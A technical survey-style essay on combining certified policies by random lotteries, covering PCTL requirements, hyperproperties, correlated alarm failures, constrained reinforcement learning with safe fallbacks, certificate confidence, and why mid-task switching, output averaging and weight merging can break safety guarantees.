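From the starting state s, policy 1 goes straight to the handover at a, while policy 2 goes to state b first. After the handover, both stay in state c, where the operator is in control.

| Policy | Run | Where the handover is certain to come next |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | s, a, c, c, … | At s |
| Policy 2 | s, b, a, c, c, … | At b |

Each policy meets the requirement with certainty, but an even lottery over the two meets it only half the time. At s, the operator knows only that the handover will come next with probability 50%. If the system goes to b, the handover is then certain to come next, so the operator has one step's notice. If it goes straight to a, the handover happens without adequate warning, and the system never returns to a, so no later handover can meet the requirement.

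More generally, if policy 1 has weight w, the handover comes next after s with probability w. If w is below 90%, every run of policy 1 lacks notice, so the lottery meets the requirement with probability 1 − w. If w is at least 90%, the warning at s is good enough for every run.

| Weight on policy 1 | Probability that the operator gets notice |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% |

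If stakeholders renegotiate the weights by one percentage point, the lottery could go from full compliance to almost none, a jump that never happens with an average limit.

Replacing the initial draw with a coin flip at s does not help, because it produces the same runs with the same probabilities.

### Announcing the draw

The system can restore the property by telling the operator at the start which policy it drew. In the model, the announcement splits s into two states, s₁ and s₂. At s₁, the handover is certain to come next. State s₂ leads to b, where the handover is also certain to come next. The operator therefore gets notice in every run, whatever the weights.

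This works for any PCTL requirement that all the components meet. After the announcement, events have exactly the same probabilities as under the selected component alone, so a formula that is true at the start of that component's runs is also true right after the announcement.

The announcement splits state s into two copies, s₁ and s₂, which changes what the operator can infer but not the probability of any run. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, describe how to split a state without affecting a formula at earlier points. For every path formula inside it, the copies' probabilities must average to the probability at the original state. "The handover comes next" meets this condition, because its probabilities are 100% at s₁ and 0% at s₂, which average to the original 50%. But "the operator gets notice" fails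 it, because its probability is 100% at both copies and only 50% at s.

A verifier can overlook the problem if the model includes information the operator cannot see. Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate PCTL formulas at *histories*, the sequences of states visited so far. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) instead pairs each state with the current content of the policy's memory, which never changes at random. But if an engineer extended this definition so that the memory could hold the result of a random draw, s would again split in two, and the lottery would pass the check even though the operator's screen showed nothing. For a requirement about notice, the model's states should contain only what the operator can see.

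The announcement should reach only the operator, because the draw must still stay hidden from visitors and adversaries.

### Limits that apply at every point

A different nested requirement is that, at every point before a failure, the probability of a later failure is at most c. This requirement survives mixing without any announcement. It covers only points before a failure because in many models the system stays in the failed state, so a single failure could otherwise break the requirement automatically.

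To see why, take any history h that the lottery can produce. The history is evidence about which component is running, so each component's weight changes from wᵢ to wᵢ(h), by the same use of Bayes' rule as for the keen and reluctant commuters. The probability of a later failure is then

P(failure | h) = w₁(h)P₁(failure | h) + … + wₙ(h)Pₙ(failure | h),

where the sum includes only components that could have produced h. Each of these keeps the risk at h to at most c, because its own certificate covers every history that it can produce. The weighted average is therefore at most c too.

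The handover requirement fails because it requires notice "at some point", which is in effect a long chain of alternatives joined by "or", whereas "at every point" would join the conditions by "and". Policy 1 gives notice at s and policy 2 gives it at b, and neither certificate covers the other place.

*Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) gives two more examples of properties that survive. The first requires that at every point the system has at least a 95% chance of reaching a good state within five steps. The second requires that at every point the system is at least twice as likely to reach a good state within five steps as a bad state within ten. The second property compares two probabilities, but it survives for the same reason, since the good-state probability minus twice the bad-state probability is also a weighted average over the components.

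However, "at every point" must apply to all runs. Suppose a specification requires only that in at least 90% of runs, the chance of avoiding a crash stays at 90% or more throughout. Two policies drive a vehicle to the same destination. Policy 1 always takes a bridge, slowly and safely. Policy 2 takes a safe road 90% of the time and otherwise takes the bridge at full speed, where it always crashes. Policy 2 barely complies, because in the 90% of runs that take the safe road, the chance of avoiding a crash is 90% at the start and 100% once the vehicle is on that road.

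A lottery with 20% of the weight on policy 1 takes the bridge in 20% + 80% × 10% = 28% of runs. At the entrance to the bridge, the chance of avoiding a crash is 20/28, or about 71%. The lottery therefore meets the condition only in the 72% of runs that don't take the bridge, so it breaks the specification, although it crashes less often than policy 2. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2017) includes a requirement of the same form: with probability at least 80%, whenever the temperature exceeds 30°, there must be at least a 50% chance that it will eventually stay below 24°.

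A requirement that joins two probability thresholds with "or" can fail under mixing, even if it applies at every point in every run, just as it can for the probabilities of reaching one of two goals. Suppose that pedestrians need to be able to predict a robot, so at each junction it must turn left with probability at least 90% *or* turn right with probability at least 90%. "Always left" and "always right" both meet this requirement. If the robot picks one of these policies at random with equal probability before it starts, it has a 50% chance of turning each way at the first junction, which violates the requirement. It complies at later junctions because the first turn reveals which policy it picked.

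Ohlmann and colleagues found a related effect in experiments with a robot that crosses slippery ground towards a goal. They maximized the probability that the robot always stays where it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding the dangerous edges on the way to the goal. In one of their two test grids, the trade-off curve was not convex. Combinations between two points on the curve may be unachievable, unlike with ordinary event probabilities, so they left the points unconnected.

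### Keeping a secret

Other requirements, called *hyperproperties*, describe correctness as a relation between multiple executions of a system (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*). For example, a program may have to terminate with the same probability whatever secret it starts with, so that nobody can learn anything about the secret by watching whether it terminates. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a system in which one action lets an attacker infer from a public variable whether a secret number is positive, while another action reveals nothing.

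Suppose each component produces the same distribution of public outputs for secret x as for secret y. If the lottery also uses the same weights for both secrets, the mixture's output distribution is the same weighted average in both cases. The property therefore survives mixing as long as the draw is independent of the secret.

A mixture of policies can leak a secret that no component leaks if the random choice between them depends on that secret. Suppose a medical records system has two versions, one that always answers in one second and one that always answers in two, whatever the patient's diagnosis. If the system picks the fast version 80% of the time for patients with a certain disease and 20% of the time for everyone else, the answer time reveals information about the diagnosis. Someone who thought a patient had a 50% chance of having the disease should raise that to 80% after a fast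 answer.

The converse fails, because a mixture can keep a secret that every component leaks. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and one component publishes it while the other publishes its opposite. Anyone who knows which component is running can work out the secret. But if a fair coin flip chooses the component, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Announcing which component was chosen, the kind of announcement that repairs the handover, would expose the secret here, but it is harmless if every component keeps the secret by itself.

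### Two alarms that fail independently

Independence between events is easier to break. Suppose a plant has two alarms whose reliability depends on the policy in use. Under each policy, the alarms fail independently of each other.

| | First alarm fails | Second alarm fails | Both fail | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Policy 2 | 30% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
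| Even lottery | 20% | 20% | 5% | 4% |

Both alarms fail in 5% of the lottery's runs, although multiplying their failure rates gives 4%. The alarms still do not affect each other, but the draw affects both. If the first alarm fails, the lottery is three times as likely to have picked policy 2 as policy 1, so the second alarm fails with probability 25% instead of 20%.

In general, if the first alarm fails with probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the two policies and the second with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the probability that both fail exceeds the prediction by

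w₁w₂(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂).

Independence therefore survives if at least one alarm is equally reliable under both policies. If a different alarm is less reliable under each policy, assuming independence instead overestimates how often both fail. For example, if the first alarm fails in 10% of runs under one policy and 30% under the other, and the second fails in 30% and 10%, both fail in only 3% of runs.

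This matters for safety arguments based on redundancy, which multiply the failure rates of several safeguards. The error grows with the number of safeguards. Four alarms of the kind in the table all fail in 0.41% of the even lottery's runs, compared with a predicted 0.16%. A small weight on a bad policy can make the error much larger. Suppose each of two alarms fails 0.1% of the time under a policy with 99% of the weight and 30% of the time under a policy with 1%. Each alarm fails in about 0.4% of runs across the mixture, so assuming independence gives a double-failure rate of 0.0016%. The true rate is 0.09%, about 57 times as high.

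An auditor who tests the two alarms in separate runs of the lottery would measure each failure rate correctly but miss the correlation between them. The developer can avoid the error by multiplying the rates for each policy separately. The event that both alarms fail is an ordinary event, so a limit on its probability survives mixing. If the alarms are independent under every policy and each fails in at most 30% of runs under every policy, then both fail in at most 9% of runs under any lottery.

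### Whether an algorithm can find a suitable policy

Developers also need to find policies that meet nested requirements. This problem, called *synthesis*, is harder than it looks. Bordais and colleagues explain that synthesis requires a single policy that satisfies the whole formula, whereas ordinary model checking of an MDP may use a different policy for each probability in the formula.

Recent papers disagree about whether synthesis for PCTL is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can always correctly decide whether a suitable policy exists. Bordais and colleagues describe it as undecidable. Ohlmann and colleagues do too in their introduction, but later list the problem as unknown because they say the existing proofs need logics slightly more expressive than PCTL, such as ones with step limits or weighted sums of probabilities.

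The original theorem supports Bordais and colleagues. In *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved that the general problem is undecidable for PCTL itself when policies may depend on the whole history, whether or not they randomize. Their formulas use no step limits or weighted sums, only claims that something happens with probability one, happens with positive probability, or eventually happens with probability exactly 5/8. Any other value strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 5/8. Ohlmann and colleagues' version of PCTL can also express the exact probability, by requiring a probability of at least 5/8 that the event happens and at least 3/8 that it never does. The general problem is therefore undecidable in their version too.

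Synthesis for *safe PCTL* remains open, and Ohlmann and colleagues also list it as unknown. This fragment excludes "eventually" and allows "not" only in front of basic facts, so the 2006 proof does not apply. Safe PCTL can express a limit on risk at every point, but it cannot express the handover requirement.

Another PCTL problem was open for more than 30 years, which may have added to the confusion. The problem is to decide whether a given formula is true in at least one Markov chain, without fixing an MDP. Chodil and Kučera proved that this is undecidable too, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G. It follows that no system of proof rules can derive exactly the PCTL formulas that are true in every Markov chain.

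Restricting the policies or the formulas can make synthesis decidable. Baumgartner and colleagues fix the policy's memory in advance, for example to the last ten states, and translate the requirement into equations and inequalities whose solutions are the suitable policies. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that bounded memory also makes a more general logic decidable. *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, by Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, gives an algorithm for formulas whose thresholds are all 0 or 1, but the resulting policy may need a counter that grows without limit.

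| Requirement | Policies considered | Is synthesis decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any PCTL formula | Unlimited memory | No |
| Any PCTL formula | Memory fixed in advance | Yes |
| PCTL with thresholds of 0 and 1 only | Unlimited memory | Yes |
| Step-limited condition at every point | Unlimited memory, no random choices | Yes |
| Step-limited condition at every point | Unlimited memory, random choices allowed | No |
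| Safe PCTL | Unlimited memory | Open |

The results of Bordais and colleagues for step-limited conditions suggest a practical approach. For requirements like their two examples, which survive mixing, a developer can use an algorithm, where one exists, to find policies without random choices and then mix them freely. Ohlmann and colleagues offer an algorithm for part of safe PCTL. It finds a suitable policy whenever some policy could meet the requirement with all its thresholds slightly raised.

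Logics for hyperproperties are also undecidable in general, but *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, April 2026) identifies a useful class that algorithms can often check in polynomial time. Properties in this class compare weighted sums of probabilities, such as the chances of reaching two different states.

One example from Gerlach and colleagues is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, use the first toss if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Gerlach and colleagues test whether this still works if the bias can vary from toss to toss, with one side's probability anywhere between 59% and 61%. Their program calculates the largest and smallest possible difference between the probabilities of the two results. The results need not be equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more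 than 0.1.

To find a policy that makes two probabilities exactly equal, Gerlach and colleagues look for one policy under which the first probability is at least the second and another under which it is at most the second. A suitable random mix of the two policies makes the probabilities equal, even if neither policy does so alone.

If every component makes two probabilities equal, or keeps them within ε of each other, so does every lottery over the components. But a lottery can violate a requirement that the probabilities be *at least* ε apart, even if every component meets it. If one policy favours the first outcome by 20 percentage points and another favours the second by 20, an even lottery favours neither. This can happen because the requirement allows either probability to be the larger one. Gerlach and colleagues show that allowing this comparison in combined requirements also makes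 verification harder. The problem becomes NP-complete, even when all the probabilities concern the same set of final states.

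## A new policy mixed with a safe fallback, with guarantees learned from data

A developer may have a mediocre policy with a full safety certificate and a promising new policy with little evidence of its safety. The developer can mix the two in a lottery, using the certified policy as a *fallback* and giving the new one a small weight that grows as evidence accumulates.

Researchers use such lotteries in *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. The cost can be any harm that adds up over an episode. The system starts without knowing the MDP's transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate the cost of a policy it has never tried.

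### The largest safe weight

Suppose a safety team accepts harmful replies in at most 0.5% of conversations. The fallback chatbot gives a harmful reply in 0.2% of conversations, and the evidence so far shows only that the new chatbot's rate is at most 2%. If the lottery picks the new chatbot with probability w, its overall rate is at most 2w + 0.2(1 − w) per cent, because expected values are linear. This bound meets the team's limit if w is at most 0.3/1.8 = 1/6.

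In general, let c be the limit, f the fallback's cost and b an upper bound on the new policy's cost, with f below c and b above it. The largest safe weight on the new policy is

w = (c − f)/(b − f).

The new policy's weight is the fallback's margin below the limit divided by the sum of that margin and the amount by which the new policy might exceed the limit. With several limits, the developer calculates a weight for each and uses the smallest.

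| Upper bound on the new chatbot's rate | Largest safe weight |
|---|---|
| 100% (no evidence) | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 37.5% |
| 0.5% or less | 100% |

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, note that a doctor who knows nothing about a treatment can still keep the share of people it harms below 5% by treating a random 5% of patients. The formula gives the same 5% limit with c = 5%, f = 0 and b = 100%. Jin and Egami call this rule trivial because it ignores everything that could be learned from data about who benefits.

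A weight of 1/6 keeps the lottery within its limit, but one conversation in six goes to a chatbot that may be four times over it. The formula also works only for limits on averages. If a rule must never be broken, c and f are both zero, so the weight must also be zero until someone proves that the new policy never breaks the rule either.

### A weight that grows with the evidence

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) give the new policy a weight of zero at first and raise it step by step. Their system first trains in a simulator, where breaking the limit does no harm. It samples many versions of a task and selects representatives so that almost every version is close to one of them. For each representative, it learns a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. It also learns one fallback that is safe on all of them.

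The real task is a new version with unknown transition probabilities. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate and gives it a weight of zero, so that only the fallback runs.
2. After each episode, it compares the average reward and cost since the last change of weight with the predictions from training. If the gap is too large for chance and training errors to explain, it discards the candidate and returns to step 1.
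3. If the predictions hold for long enough, it raises the candidate's weight and starts a new comparison.
4. Once the weight is close to 100%, it stops raising it.

In each episode, the system randomly picks either the fallback or the candidate. The first increase in the candidate's weight, which is its probability of being picked, has to allow for a prediction that is wrong by the full range of possible values. If the fallback's margin is a twentieth of that range, the first weight is 1/21, or about 5%. Each comparison then gives a tighter bound on the candidate's cost, which justifies a higher weight. When training errors are negligible, every further increase multiplies the odds of picking the candidate by 1.5. The weight is 28% after six increases, including the first, 74% after eleven and 96% after sixteen.

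Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every lottery the system runs meets the limit. The average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards a small remainder caused by training errors. The main assumption is that a single policy stays below the limit by some fixed margin in every version of the task. For self-driving cars, this would mean a way of driving that avoids collisions on every road. The number of real episodes needed grows at least with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires at least four times as many episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

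The experiments used a 7 × 7 grid in which a simulated agent has to reach a goal. Each step into an unsafe cell adds a safety penalty of 10, and the expected total, with later penalties counting for less, must not exceed 1.5. The agent sometimes moves in a random direction. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe cells when random moves are rare, and a path around the edge when they are common. The fallback was the best policy for the highest rate of random moves, which is also safe at every lower rate. On ten test tasks, the new method and three existing ones all stayed within the limit. The new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the other three.

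### Checking each policy before it runs

A learner can also stay within the limit without running an unproven policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that runs a new policy only if that policy passes a cautious test by itself. The limit applies to the expected total over an episode, not to each step, so a drone may briefly use a lot of energy as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

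The algorithm can handle tasks with too many states to list in a table. It describes each state and action by a fixed number of features and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in them, a technique called *linear function approximation*. Each episode has these steps:

1. From the data so far, the algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of safety. Both move towards the true values as data accumulate.
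2. It defines a family of policies that favour actions with a high score. The score is the optimistic reward, with a bonus for exploring, plus λ times the pessimistic safety estimate. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious.
3. It tests the policy with the largest permitted λ. If even this one fails the limit under the pessimistic estimate, the fallback runs for the whole episode.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a small λ whose policy still passes, halving the range of possible values at each attempt, and runs that policy.

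The proof uses a lottery between the fallback and the best safe policy to show that the algorithm won't have to use the fallback forever. Under pessimistic estimates, the best safe policy may seem to exceed the limit by some amount e, but once there are enough data about the fallback, its estimate is below the limit by a clear margin m. By the safe-weight formula, a lottery with weight m/(m + e) on the best safe policy then passes the test, so at least one policy passes. As e shrinks, the lottery approaches the best safe policy. The algorithm never has to construct this lottery, but it finds policies that do about as well.

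Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the limit. The number of episodes that use the fallback grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The total loss of reward grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so running a hundred times as many cuts the average loss per episode about tenfold. The proof assumes a fallback with a known margin, the same starting state in every episode and only one limit. With several limits, λ becomes a list of numbers, and the algorithm can no longer find it by halving a single range. In simulations, the algorithm never broke the limit, while an earlier one by Ghosh and colleagues did.

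### When only the average over training meets the limit

Many learning algorithms have a weaker guarantee that covers only the average over all the policies they tried. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, which meets the limit, but every second episode uses a policy that exceeds it.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, distinguish two ways to count violations of a limit. *Weak violation* adds up all deviations from the limit, so episodes below it offset episodes above it. *Strong violation* adds up only the excesses. If 1,000 episodes alternate between 0.3 above the limit and 0.3 below it, the weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 500 × 0.3 = 150. They argue that strong violation is the right measure for systems such as automated anaesthesia,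 where a good result for one patient does not undo harm to another.

Costs alternate like this because many algorithms multiply cost by an adjustable penalty weight. They raise the weight when the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below, and each change shifts the policy too far.

The weak guarantee does apply if the developer stores every policy from training and draws one at random with equal odds, which gives an expected cost of 0.5. But a developer who deploys only the last policy may get one of those with a cost of 0.8.

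Zuo and colleagues add terms that damp the oscillation. They also tighten the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the system learns. To control weak violation, the total margin only has to offset the total error. To control strong violation, the margin has to cover the error in each episode, so it must not shrink faster than the errors do. The total strong violation then stays almost constant however long training lasts, and the policies themselves, not just their average, approach the best safe policy. The best earlier method with a guarantee for the last policy had a violation bound that grew about 370-fold between a thousand and a million episodes.

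Averaging can hide the same problem in experimental results. If two training runs swing between 0.2 and 0.8 in opposite directions, their average stays flat at 0.5. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore plots single runs. Damping terms greatly reduced the oscillation over 15,000 policy updates in a small simulated task.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rules out violations in every episode, including the first. It again uses the lottery with a fallback. In each episode, the algorithm adjusts its policy towards higher estimated rewards, then moves it to the closest policy that meets the limit under optimistic cost estimates. Using optimistic estimates keeps promising policies available, but the chosen policy may break the real limit. The algorithm therefore calculates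 a pessimistic upper bound on the policy's cost and uses the safe-weight formula to turn this bound into a probability of running the fallback instead. Before the first episode, the bound is the largest possible cost. If no policy meets the limit even under the optimistic estimates, the algorithm runs the fallback with certainty.

With high probability, each of these lotteries meets the limit on its own, not just on average across episodes. The average probability of using the fallback falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. At the end, the algorithm combines all the lotteries into a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the lotteries did on average, and this policy also meets the limit. Li and colleagues support these results with proofs, not experiments.

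The guarantee requires a fallback whose harm rate is strictly below the limit. If the developer knows the fallback but not its harm rate, the algorithm runs only the fallback until its measured harm rate is clearly low enough. This can take a long time when harm is rare. For the chatbots, with harm rates of 0.2% and 0.5%, reaching 95% confidence under the stopping rule would take about 11 million of the planned 100 million conversations, although statistical methods designed for rare events would need far fewer. If the developer doesn't know any safe policy, the algorithm must find one by trial and error. Its total violation then has a fixed upper bound but is no longer zero. The fallback it finds chooses uniformly at random among all the policies tried during the search, some of which may break the limit on their own.

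"Zero violation" in this work means that the mixture meets the limit on average, before a policy is drawn. Li and colleagues prevent one episode from compensating for another, but within each episode the fallback's low rate still offsets the new policy's higher one. A user who draws the new chatbot may therefore face a rate of 2%. The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues avoids this weakness because each policy has to pass the test on its own.

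### Confidence in many certificates at once

All these guarantees hold only with high probability, because the data may be misleading. A certificate with 95% confidence comes from a test that wrongly approves an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time. If a lottery has 20 components, the developer wants to know how likely all 20 certificates are to be correct.

The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities. For 20 certificates at 95% confidence, the sum is 20 × 5% = 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the errors are independent, all 20 certificates are correct with probability 36%. At 99.9% confidence, the sum is 2%, so all 20 are correct with probability at least 98%, whether or not the errors are independent.

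Higher confidence takes relatively few extra tests. Suppose a chatbot passes if it gives no harmful reply in n test conversations. If its true rate of conversations with a harmful reply is above 0.5%, it passes with probability less than 0.995ⁿ. That is below 5% for n = 598 and below 0.1% for n = 1,379. With 2.3 times as many tests, the upper limit on the chance of wrongly passing the chatbot is 50 times lower.

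*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the union bound to policies that a system observes, such as those of careful drivers with different destinations. The system doesn't know the limits these drivers obey, but it can infer that any lottery over their policies obeys them too. To be confident about all the policies at once, it needs a number of runs per policy that grows logarithmically with the number of policies times the number of limits. With three limits and 95% joint confidence, 20 policies need about 73% more runs each than a single policy would.

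Ni and Kamgarpour also divide the permitted error among the policies from training. Their overall guarantee can fail with probability 26δ + 9δ ln N, where δ is the basic error level and N is the number of task versions needed to represent almost all the others. For N = 100 and 95% overall confidence, δ must be about 0.07%.

### The damage from one false certificate

A false certificate does limited damage if the component has a small weight. Suppose every certificate states that a component fails in at most a share c of its runs, but the certificate for component j is false. In the worst case, this component always fails. The lottery's failure probability is then at most

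(1 − wⱼ)c + wⱼ,

which exceeds c by less than wⱼ. With 20 equally weighted components and c = 1%, one false certificate can raise the failure probability from 1% to at most 5.95%.

This also gives the developer a guarantee without the union bound. Suppose the developer fixes the weights before testing and moves the weight of any component that fails its test to a safe fallback. If each test wrongly approves an unsafe component at most 5% of the time, the probability that the lottery draws a wrongly approved component is at most 5%, however many components there are. The lottery's overall failure probability, over the randomness of both the tests and the run, is therefore at most c + 5%.

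The developer must not choose the weights after seeing the results. If 20 unsafe policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so a developer who gives all the weight to the policies that passed will usually deploy an unsafe one.

Jin and Egami's method uses data from an experiment to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a conversation with an AI designed to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. For each new person, it tests the hypothesis that the treatment would leave them worse off, and recommends treatment only if the evidence against this is strong enough. The probability of harming a new person is then at most a chosen level, such as 5%, averaged over both the people who might arrive and the data sets the experiment might have produced.

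This guarantee limits the share of people harmed to 5% on average over repeated experiments, which is different from being 95% confident that a particular policy is safe. A method could meet it by harming 5% of people whatever the data, or by harming nobody after 19 experiments out of 20 and everybody after the other one. Because the guarantee limits an average, it still holds for a mixture without a union bound, again provided that the weights don't depend on the data.

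### Testing the lottery directly

The developer can also test the lottery as a single policy. If 598 conversations, each with a new draw, produce no harmful reply, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the lottery meets the 0.5% limit. The table compares this with testing 20 components separately, assuming no test finds a harmful reply.

| Test | Conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
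| Each component at 95% | 11,960 | No joint guarantee from the union bound |
| Each component at 99.75% | 23,920 | All 20 meet the limit, with 95% confidence |
| Each component at 99.9% | 27,580 | All 20 meet the limit, with 98% confidence |
| The lottery at 95% | 598 | The lottery meets the limit, with 95% confidence |

The direct test needs far fewer conversations because it proves much less. A component with a weight of 5% handles only about 30 of the 598 conversations, and its own rate of harm could be as high as 10% even if the lottery meets the limit. The result also applies only to the weights tested, so the developer has to repeat the test whenever stakeholders renegotiate them. After about 40 changes of weights, certifying every component at 99.75% would have taken fewer conversations.

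## Switching mid-task and merging weights

Engineers can also combine policies by switching between them during an episode, averaging their outputs, merging their neural network weights, or running several together. A proof about lotteries does not apply to any of these operations, even though people call some of them mixing too.

### Redrawing at each step

Suppose a hospital robot passes two junctions on its way to a ward. It can safely turn left twice and go through the east wing, or turn right twice and go through the west wing. One left and one right turn, in either order, take it into an operating theatre. One policy always turns left and the other always turns right. Each policy is safe on every run, and so is picking one at random before the run and following it throughout, whatever the probabilities.

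If the robot instead picks a policy at random at each junction, with equal odds, its two turns differ half the time, so half of its runs end in an operating theatre. Uneven odds make this less common but don't prevent it. If the robot picks "always right" 1% of the time, about 2% of runs fail, although neither policy ever fails by itself.

Both certificates are still correct. The certificate for "always right" covers only the situations that this policy can reach from the start, which don't include the second junction after a left turn. Redrawing the policy mid-task can put "always right" in control at that junction, where a right turn is dangerous. A developer who imitates the lottery step by step, as Kuhn's theorem allows, avoids this because the weight of "always right" falls to zero after a left turn. The developer can also certify both policies for a shared set of safe states that neither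 policy ever leaves.

A chatbot that averages two models' probabilities for the next word behaves as if it picked one of the models at random for each word. Suppose one model recommends "two tablets every eight hours" and the other "one tablet every four hours", and both doses are safe. The chatbot could recommend "two tablets every four hours", which is twice the dose.

Switching can be safe if somebody verifies the combined policy as a whole, as Berthon and colleagues do for policies that work in rounds.

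### When alternation reverses a long-run result

Redrawing can also break limits on averages and probabilities. The standard example is Parrondo's games, a pair of gambling games in which a player wins or loses one unit per round. In game A, the player wins with probability 49%. In game B, the player wins with probability 9% if their total is a multiple of three and 74% otherwise.

*Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) considers a player who starts at zero and tries to gain three units before losing three. The player fails more often than not when playing either of two games alone, but succeeds 51% of the time if a fair coin picks the game before every round. The opponent's position is more relevant to safety, because two policies that are each good for the opponent combine into a bad one.

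| How the game is chosen | Player is first to gain 3 | Opponent is first to gain 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always game A | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Always game B | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Even lottery, one draw at the start | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| New draw every round | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Suppose a rule requires the opponent to come out ahead at least half the time. Both games satisfy it, and so does picking one of them at random at the start and playing it throughout, whatever the odds of picking each, but picking again at random every round breaks the rule.

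This again happens because each game changes the situations in which the other is played. When game B is played alone, the player's total is a multiple of three in 38% of rounds in the long run. Mixing in rounds of game A lowers this to 34%, so the player faces the bad odds less often and wins 51.6% of the rounds of game B instead of 49.1%. That gain outweighs the losses in game A. *On Parrondo's paradox* derives general conditions for such reversals by treating the games as random walks whose odds repeat at regular intervals.

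Control engineers face a similar problem. They call a controller *stable* if every deviation from the target eventually dies out. Suppose a machine has two deviations, x and y, and two controllers that change them at these rates per second:

Controller 1: x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −y

Controller 2: x′ = −x and y′ = −10x − y

Both controllers are stable, but each temporarily lets one deviation increase the other. If the machine starts at x = 0 and y = 1 and uses only controller 1, the total deviation (the distance from zero) rises to 3.7 after one second and falls below 0.01 within ten. If it instead starts with controller 1 and switches every second, the total deviation is 3.7 after one second, 13.5 after two and 49 after three. Each switch comes before the deviation has had time to shrink, and the next controller amplifies it again.

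Real systems may switch at random times. Lawley, Mattingly and Reed (2013) prove in *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* that for controllers of this form, if the feeding effect is strong enough, the deviation almost surely grows without limit at some intermediate switching rates. Slow switching is harmless because the machine has time to settle under each controller. Very fast switching is also harmless here because the machine behaves as if it followed the average of the two controllers, which is stable.

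A test at one switching rate is therefore weak evidence about another. Lawley and colleagues construct systems with more variables in which increasing the rate changes the outcome between dying out and growing as many times as desired. They also identify a case in which switching is safe at any rate. Each controller belongs to a class that shrinks the total deviation at every moment, so the deviation keeps shrinking whichever controller is active.

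### Averaging outputs

Suppose a robot approaches a pillar and must pass at least 0.7 metres from its centre to avoid hitting it. One policy steers the robot 1 metre to the left of the centre, and the other steers it 1 metre to the right. If the robot chooses between the policies with a fair coin flip, it always avoids the pillar, but if it averages their steering commands, it drives straight into it. Even with 80% of the weight on the left-hand policy, the robot passes only 0.6 metres from the centre and hits the pillar.

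Averaging can also make stable controllers unstable. *On the stability of planar randomly switched systems* (2012) studies pairs of stable systems that have an unstable weighted average. Changing −10x to +10x in the second controller above turns the two controllers into such a pair. Each is still stable by itself, but their average is x′ = −x + 5y and y′ = 5x − y, under which a deviation with x = y grows about 55-fold every second.

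### Merging weights

*Model merging* combines the weights of several neural networks (the numbers that determine their behaviour) into a single network without further training. The merged network takes no more computing power to run than one of the originals (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Developers usually merge models that were fine-tuned from the same base model. In the simplest method, they calculate how fine-tuning changed each model's weights, then add a weighted sum of these changes to the base model's weights.

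A network's behaviour is not linear in its weights, so a merged network may not behave like an average of its parents. For example, an alarm could add the outputs of two internal units, one with input weight 1 that responds when a room is too warm and one with input weight −1 that responds when it is too cold. A second alarm could have the same units in the opposite order. Both alarms work, but averaging their weights gives each unit an input weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged alarm never sounds.

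Song and Zheng point out that models with a common base largely avoid this particular mismatch, because their units keep the roles they had before fine-tuning. For two weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, the survey also gives a bound on the loss of the merged model, where loss is the average error that training tries to reduce:

loss of the midpoint ≤ average of the two losses + (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights change. For a lottery, the expected loss is exactly the average of the policies' losses. The bound for a merge is useful only if L is known, and it covers only the average loss, so it can't rule out a particular behavior in a merged model.

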